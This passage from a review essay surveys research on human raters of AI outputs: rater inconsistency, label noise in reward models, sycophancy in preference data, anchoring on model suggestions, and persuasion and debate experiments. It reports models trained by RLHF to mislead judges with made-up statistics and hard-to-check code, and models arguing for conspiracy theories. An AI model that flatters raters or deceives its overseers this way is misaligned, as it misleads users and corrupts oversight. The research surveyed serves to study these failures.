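The second dataset Ghafouri and colleagues studied was PluriHarms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created it by asking 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline prompts because they wanted to study disagreement. The participants rated users' requests, not models' answers, so the scores are not preference labels, although similar ratings can help decide what a model should refuse.

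Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for prompts with similar meanings, including three pairs they considered equivalent, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

A developer can't judge from this figure alone how worried to be. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. The individual changes cancelled out, so the average scores were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. In another pair, about overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor, 24% of people gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would remove the effect of wording in the first pair but not in the second.

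The researchers' view that the reactor prompts are equivalent is disputable. One mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, and some people might reasonably consider the second less sinister. If they do, part of the 15-point gap is a real difference in judgment.

### Whether filtering removes noise or people

To find inconsistent raters across the whole of PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

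$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift in mean ratings from filtering, but dropping the less consistent half, those above the median, would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

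According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters also flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the analysis described in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of inconsistent raters on 11. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The relevant figure for a developer that keeps only the consistent raters is 11.3%.

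The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm on the same subject. A rater who gives 10 to a request for warning signs of self-harm and 90 to a request for methods draws a sensible distinction but has a higher variance within the theme. Someone who gives both 90 looks more consistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, and filtering might remove people who judge each request on its merits.

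Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict a rater's ratio, so their filter would probably not exclude any one demographic group. It would still exclude many people with more permissive views. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

Other filters also flag dissenting annotators as poor workers. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters on two datasets. Separate quality checks had already identified the spammers in each dataset, meaning people who answer without doing the task properly. One dataset contained safety ratings from 123 people, 19 of them spammers. The other was an opinion survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers.

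The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of people. When they removed more, they increasingly discarded honest raters with unusual opinions, and the average label moved away from the honest raters' average. In the opinion survey, no filter classified people more accurately than treating everyone as honest. However, a 5% limit leaves most of the spammers in the data.

Most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. Those who stood out usually gave the same answer repeatedly instead of clicking at random. If the majority answers "not harmful" to 80% of questions, someone who always clicks that button agrees with the majority 80% of the time. A careful rater who worries about different things could score lower and be removed first. Attention checks or repeated questions are safer than filtering by agreement because they don't penalise people for holding a minority view.

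### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement in two datasets of open-ended requests, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair of answers as contested if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and noted likely reasons for the disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, raters disagreed over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved an answer of 356 words or 53. Formatting was a reason in 20% and 32% of pairs respectively, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and factual or other errors in 14%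 and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than mistakes. But the samples are small, and the researchers inferred the reasons from the answers without asking the raters. A rater who chose the 356-word answer may have liked the detail, or may have assumed, without reading it closely, that a longer answer was more careful.

Standard reward models predicted about as clear a winner for contested pairs as for pairs on which raters agreed, even when the training data included every individual label. Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of pairs better with a model that represented each answer's reward as a range of values.

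Outsiders can study disagreement among raters only if a developer publishes it. The first public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement and gave only average scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual ratings, and argues that publishing them should be normal practice. It also argues that developers should choose raters as carefully as a pollster chooses a sample.

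### What predicts raters' choices

Preference records can also show which qualities tend to win. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, hh-rlhf. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a formula to the human choices:

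$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. With a weight of 0.24 and everything else equal, the answer with more of the feature would win 56% of the time. No single feature had an effect much larger than this.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, so training on the data would reward both flattery and honesty to some extent.

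A list of 23 features can miss whatever its compilers did not think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead used a method that discovers features from the data. In seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what made choices predictable.

The 2023 analysis did not distinguish between agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human graders about 92% of the time.

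In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, raters chose it about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries, raters chose it 52% of the time.

Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In hh-rlhf, that answer's lead was 14.5 percentage points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 for invalid claims about morality or relationships. The pattern in Chatbot Arena was more worrying, with a lead of 14.2 points for the valid claims and 23.4 for the invalid ones. In Community Alignment, the lead was 4.1 points for the valid claims, and raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer for the invalid ones.

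One possible explanation is that Chatbot Arena's voters were often judging answers about their own lives, while hh-rlhf's paid raters only imagined having written the request. People may find it easier to accept a correction meant for someone else. But the two datasets also involved different people, questions and models, so the comparison can't isolate the reason.

Every analysis of this kind has the same problem. An answer that agrees with the user may also be warmer, shorter or better written, and statistical adjustment corrects only for measured differences. To find out whether agreement itself makes people prefer an answer, researchers have to write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they agree with the user, then ask people to choose between them.

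## Experiments on people rating model outputs

Labelling records show what raters chose, but not what they would have chosen if the task had been different. Experiments can show this because researchers deliberately change part of the task. Wu, for example, changed what raters saw just after they made a choice.

### Swapped choices

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and gave each 20 pairs of AI answers from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset. For each pair, participants read a conversation, saw the two answers side by side and picked the better one. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, told them it was the one they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. For four of the 20 pairs, it was actually the answer they had rejected.

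Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so by Wu's measure they failed to notice 91%. One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is known as the morning star. A participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The rate is close to the 87% in the original experiment with faces. It is not very precise, because only 50 people took part and just 11 of them made all 18 objections. The published range of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow, because it treats all 200 swaps as independent. Another nine participants noticed swaps but never objected, and described them only in a questionnaire at the end.

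The reasons people gave suggest that many still had their original choice in mind. For 69 of the 200 swaps, the reason fitted the answer they had chosen, and for 42 it fitted the answer swapped in. Another 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either. People therefore clearly defended an answer they had rejected in about a fifth of cases, well below 91%.

It's also unclear what an unnoticed swap implies for an ordinary label, because a labelling platform normally saves the rater's choice when they click and doesn't change it afterwards. As with the faces, people may have had a real preference and soon forgotten it, so the experiment shows only that raters are poor at catching errors in the record of their choices.

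Asking people the same question twice is a more direct test. In the small retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even people who had strongly preferred an answer chose it again only 74% of the time. In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people answered the same moral questions in several sessions, and their answers were less stable on the scenarios they found harder. Ratings of how similar two answers were proved much more stable in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where no repeated rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality.

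Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. This is arguably more worrying than the 91% figure, since nobody had tampered with these choices.

Models used as judges have a different problem, which is that they often abandon their choice when urged to reconsider. Wu tested fifteen models released in 2024 and 2025. Nine almost always objected when falsely told they had picked the other answer. But when Wu described their choice correctly and then urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

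### How many wrong labels a reward model tolerates

To test how much wrong labels harm reward models, Wu reversed a random share of the roughly 161,000 labels in hh-rlhf and trained two models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu then measured the reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the other in test pairs. The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

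Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the raters, changed little. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily overlook the errors.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures differ. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels is then reversed at random. The proportion of labels that favour A becomes

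$$p' = (1-s)p + s(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 73%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, reversing 30% of labels reduces $p$ to 59% and the gap to 0.37. With enough data, answer A will still score higher as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

A smaller margin does not by itself make the trained model worse. If every reward is half as large, the developer can halve $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the earlier model, and in the ideal case get the same trained model.

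Changes in the ranking matter more. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed it ranked 20% differently. Some of these differences might have appeared anyway, since two training runs on the same labels rarely agree completely. The correlation between the reward and the number of characters in an answer also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

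Wu also had the damaged reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, their picks were no better than random. This was inevitable because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which answer people prefer. The result provides little evidence about the effects of the lower error rates likely in practice.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is a concern because raters are most likely to be unsure about close pairs. But raters who guess will get about half of those pairs right, and Wu reversed all of them. Random guesses give a reward model no information about which response people prefer, whereas reversing every label trains it to prefer the wrong one.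 The test is therefore a better guide to what happens when raters share a bias that decides the close pairs than to what happens when they guess.

Random reversals can also understate the harm of labelling errors, because a much smaller share of wrong labels can change what the model learns to do if they all favour flattery or length. The figures of 16.3% and 32.6% are therefore not safe limits. They also may not apply to commercial reward models, which Wu says typically have 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The larger of Wu's two models tolerated twice as many errors, but it had a different design, so size may not be the reason.

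### Labels suggested by a model

Some labelling systems show people a model's suggested label and ask them to check it, which should save time. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this approach with 410 online workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and community health, and workers marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some people worked without suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either listed below the text or already highlighted on the form.

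People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but no faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those working alone, although they also answered an extra question about the suggestions. They adopted most of what GPT-4 proposed. Of its labels, 40% were chosen by a majority of people working alone, compared with 81% to 87% by a majority of those who saw the suggestions. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

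Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to test GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, up to a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who saw its suggestions. A company that tested its model against the second set of labels would report a much better result for the same output.

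Part of the increase could be real, since people working alone with 20 themes to consider may have overlooked some that GPT-4 correctly pointed out. People applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them, and nobody had established the true number. Comparing both sets of labels with labels from experts who had not seen the suggestions would show how much of the change was an improvement.

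Highlighting GPT-4's label also makes agreement among raters harder to interpret. All five raters chose that label only 8% of the time when working alone, compared with 38% when the form highlighted it. With the highlighting, the raters were no longer judging independently, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are more reliable.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

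Participants judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly, but they would have scored 57% by rejecting all seven. They corrected 82% of the figures with obvious mistakes, such as misplaced digits, but only 31% of those where spotting the error required understanding the reporting rules.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but made fewer false corrections, and their overall accuracy was about the same or slightly higher. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made them stricter about what counted as an error. A person who has to write a report each time they refuse an AI agent's action would have a similar incentive to approve. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct the rejected ones.

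Two other changes had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not improve accuracy. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that people quickly form a lasting impression of an AI. However, participants who missed the early errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on the subject at least a week earlier, and those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall, because four of the seven figures were wrong. If an AI made one mistake in a hundred, the same suspicion would produce mostly false alarms.

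Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers. Schroeder and colleagues had such a group but no known right answers. An experiment with both would show how often people accept a wrong suggestion when they would not have given that answer on their own.

### Confident wording

The tone of a model's answers can also influence raters. The best-known early experiment on this is in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer assertively or cautiously, without training any model to be convincing. One group of online workers scored the answers' overall quality, and another marked specific kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

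The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in normal ones. The researchers had found fewer in the cautious answers, partly because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Some of this correlation may be justified, since it is appropriate for a model to sound sure when its answer is reliable. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and the models of 2023 made cruder mistakes than current ones do.

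In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read explanations of a model's reasoning that differed in tone. They detected errors about 40% of the time when the explanation sounded confident, significantly less often than when it sounded neutral. But they did not report trusting or agreeing with the confident explanations more, so asking raters how much they trust an answer would not have revealed the effect.

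A simple label can have a similar effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each labelled as high or low confidence. Answers labelled high-confidence received an average rating of 3.77, and those labelled low-confidence received 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, although both effects were small.

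Participants then learned whether the answers were right. Their trust fell on average, and fell more after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones. In the psychology experiments, confident advisers lost credibility in the same way once people could see their track record.

### What people say they value and what they reward

Raters may know what they want from an answer and still reward something else. Chen and colleagues investigated this with data from PRISM, in which 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them. Helpfulness and factual accuracy rated highest, averaging about 90 out of 100, while reflecting the person's own values averaged 54. They then wrote prompts and scored answers from up to four models at a time. Chen and colleagues could compare answers to the same prompt and adjust for which model had written them, but this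 was not an experiment because nobody controlled how the answers differed.

Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with the scores:

| Feature of the answer | Change in score (1–100 scale) for a typical increase |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Phrases that express caution | +0.1 |
| Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI | −2.1 |

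A typical increase here means one standard deviation. People who said a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give more weight to the textual feature meant to represent it. But the features were crude. The measure of factual content, for instance, counted numbers and capitalised words, which are as common in false statements as in true ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that people don't know what they value.

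Chen and colleagues therefore tried another measure, based on how other participants had perceived each model. With this measure, people's stated priorities matched the scores they gave. People who cared relatively more about creativity, for example, tended to give higher scores to models that others had found creative. The match disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with a different quality. People seem to have some insight into what they value, at least when the question and the measure refer to the same thing.

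Participants' stated reasons for choosing an answer closely matched how helpful, factual or creative they had found it, but had little to do with its length or formatting. They also found longer answers more factual, so a rater could sincerely report choosing the more factual answer when its length had created that impression. But the longer answers might really have contained more facts, since half of all answers were 57 words or fewer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary length while keeping the content the same.

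Specific requests were more useful than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. A developer who wants to know how long answers should be would learn more by asking about length than about "helpfulness". But personal information barely improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of pairs correctly, and the most useful addition, people's written feedback, raised that by 0.13 percentage points.

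### Experts and lay raters

Whether a developer needs expert raters depends partly on what lay raters miss. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Users Cannot See*, using GPT-5.6's answers to distressed people's Reddit posts. An answer could soothe the poster, offer another way to see the situation (reframing), or endorse the poster's view of what happened and who was to blame. Endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also reinforce a one-sided account of a quarrel.

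Two raters from a university counselling programme looked for these behaviours in 60 answers. Ordinary American adults did the same for a pool of 90 answers that included those 60, with about three people rating each answer. In the table, agreement is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The two agreement columns use slightly different statistics, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

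| Behaviour | Agreement between experts | Agreement between lay raters | Cases the lay majority found | Cases the lay majority correctly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 86% |

Lay raters found only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked. They also rated answers written in the role of a friend and in the role of a therapist as similarly helpful, although the friend's answers contained more endorsement. Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on users' preferences can miss such endorsement.

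The lay raters may have been reluctant to report endorsement rather than unable to see it. The signal detection formulas used earlier for vigilance give a sensitivity of about 1.3 for each of the three behaviours, but the criterion differs. Lay raters needed much stronger evidence to say that an answer endorsed the writer's view than to say that it was soothing. If they were reluctant, the developer could flag an answer whenever one lay rater in three reports endorsement, and accept more false alarms. The sensitivity and criterion estimates are rough because they rest on only 30 confirmed instances.

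Averaging also helped. On endorsement, the average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.41, about as well as the two experts agreed with each other. This suggests that noise accounts for much of the difference between the groups. The comparison could not have shown lay raters doing better than the experts, because the experts' verdicts counted as the right answers.

In other data, online workers and experts seem to apply different standards. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports ratings of text in which agreement among workers was about 0.5. Agreement among experts was 0.80 on consistency but only 0.40 on relevance, where the workers agreed more. Agreement between the two groups never exceeded 0.25, so hiring more workers would not have brought their average rating much closer to the experts'.

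Language models can sometimes match expert judgments better than lay people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared new labels from language models and online workers with those that researchers had originally collected for 14 papers. Average agreement with the original human coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the online workers. Both figures are low, and the task was labelling texts, not judging AI answers.

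Experts may disagree about the hardest material. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts judging the same pair preferred the same report only 58% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult, this would mean that each expert chose the generally favoured report about 70% of the time, and that a majority of five would choose it about 84% of the time.

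An AI judge agreed with the experts' majority on eight of the ten pairs. It may be a cheap substitute for a panel, but ten pairs are too few to be confident. A language model also wrote the reports, so the judge could share its blind spots. The experts' votes would reveal this only if the experts did not share those blind spots too.

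## Experiments on whether persuasive AI misleads its judges

Hosking and colleagues told models to sound confident. RLHF might train a model to be convincing even without such an instruction, because an answer that persuades a rater earns the same reward whether or not it is right.

### A model that learned to sound right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether persuasive AI misleads its judges on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 freelancers through Upwork to judge the arguments. They could consult the story but had only three minutes. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the chance to run the code on their own tests.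 Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

The raters saw answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but raters approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They also accepted more of its mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
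|---|---|---|
| Story questions, people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first of these set-ups, raters' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Laziness doesn't explain this, because raters used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

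Before training, the model's errors were often easy to spot because it contradicted itself or made up irrelevant evidence. After training, it made up statistics that supported its answer. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on running a few simple tests. Some wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, which is roughly what the reward had trained the model to achieve.

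In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, which left the model without enough text to work out the answer to roughly 87% of questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model could therefore earn rewards mainly by sounding right, rather than by being right.

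Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena rewards, this time giving both models the full story. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

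The original raters did accept more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that training can produce a model that fools people, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward, and those models misled raters much less when they were wrong. The danger therefore seems to depend on how accurately the reward reflects the truth. A commercial reward model normally receives the whole prompt, but if its raters can't check a legal or medical answer, training on their labels may leave it about as bad at identifying correct answers as a reward model that was not given the story.

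### What changes people's minds

Other researchers have measured persuasion directly, by asking people's opinions before and after they talk to a model. In the largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 adults in the UK each discussed political issues with one of 19 models. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. About 40% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

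Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it more persuasive than any other strategy the researchers tried, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point of persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. This resembles the old finding that people with nothing at stake respond to the number of arguments, though here the arguments also contained information.

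The extra persuasion came with lower accuracy. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 78% of its claims under other instructions, but in only 62% when told to focus on information. Conversations in the most persuasive conditions contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

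The falsehoods seem to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A developer that rewarded persuasion could therefore end up with a less accurate model even if false claims did not make it more persuasive.

Volume also seems to explain why AI can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

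Political opinions usually have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied conspiracy theories, where it is usually clear who is right. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of these theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards then argued for or against the theory. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger.

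When GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points when promoting them but still lowered it by 11.0 when debunking them. The difference arose partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But it could still mislead people with true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Among newer models allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

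Costello and colleagues also gave the misled participants a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. A rebuttal can evidently undo a great deal of persuasion, but the design favored the correction, because it came second and the researchers told participants that the first model had misled them.

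### Why an opponent might help

Debate makes rebuttal part of the method. Each model is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to look for mistakes in what the other says. The method is based on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the hero of a story ever left the spaceship, and one falsely argues that she stayed aboard. The other only has to quote a sentence in which she is standing outside, which the judge can check without reading the story. The dishonest debater has to make every claim fit every passage the opponent might quote, while the opponent can choose the weakest claim to attack. If this holds generally, a model trained to win debates should learn to argue honestly.

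It may not hold if properly rebutting a one-sentence false claim takes ten pages, or if the judge can't tell a good rebuttal from a bad one. Irving and Askell called for experiments with human judges in 2019 because theory alone can't establish how often this happens.

Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the right answer half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

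$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{accept} \mid \text{adviser right}) + P(\text{reject} \mid \text{adviser wrong})\right]$$

If a consultant is wrong half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 40% when wrong, the judge's accuracy is 70%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy falls to 50%, because the judge accepts every wrong answer too. Consultancy is meant to represent RLHF at its worst. Ordinary assistants are wrong less than half the time, so a method that beats consultancy may not beat asking a good model and believing it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight, cites other researchers' criticism of consultancy as a benchmark.

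### The experiments with human judges

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) recounts that early experiments suggested short debates might not be enough to make judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues allowed longer exchanges and used human debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges asked questions, decided when to stop, and learned the right answer after each debate. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

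When GPT-4 took the debaters' place, debate had no advantage over consultancy. The researchers suggested that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving. In 46% of the judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. The comparison between debate and consultancy wasn't perfectly controlled, because the team introduced consultancy only after several months of debates.

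In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results with AI debaters. They used similar stories, again with verified quotations, and limited each transcript to 900 words. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy, and 60% with only the question and the two answers. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with others and gave the best explanations, so these were not average raters.

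Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters become more persuasive. They held a tournament among 20 versions of four language models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and gave each version an Elo rating, the system used in chess. Elo ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula but use a different scale, where a lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Each version received one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. The rating for the right answer was usually higher, and the gap grew as the debaters became more persuasive overall. By contrast, the judge became less accurate as lone consultants became more persuasive.

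*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested judges who, unlike judges of a science-fiction story, already had opinions about the subject. The claims concerned COVID-19, and the judges held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, left it almost unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped judges with mainstream views most. A consultant who disagreed with these judges reduced their accuracy from 65.5% to 52.6%, so having the right opinion beforehand gave them little protection from a persuasive adviser.

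In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions about little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, and neither side had a hidden text to quote from. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy.

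| Experiment | Starting accuracy | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (consultancy), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (consultancy), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

Debate finishes about ten points ahead of consultancy in every row, even though the questions differ greatly. The last row is the weakest evidence because its debate group had only about 90 people and started well below chance, and its nine-point lead over consultancy could be random variation. Combining several judges' verdicts looked more promising. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, groups were right 65% of the time after a debate, up from 46% before it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not help.

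### Detective stories and rhetorical tricks

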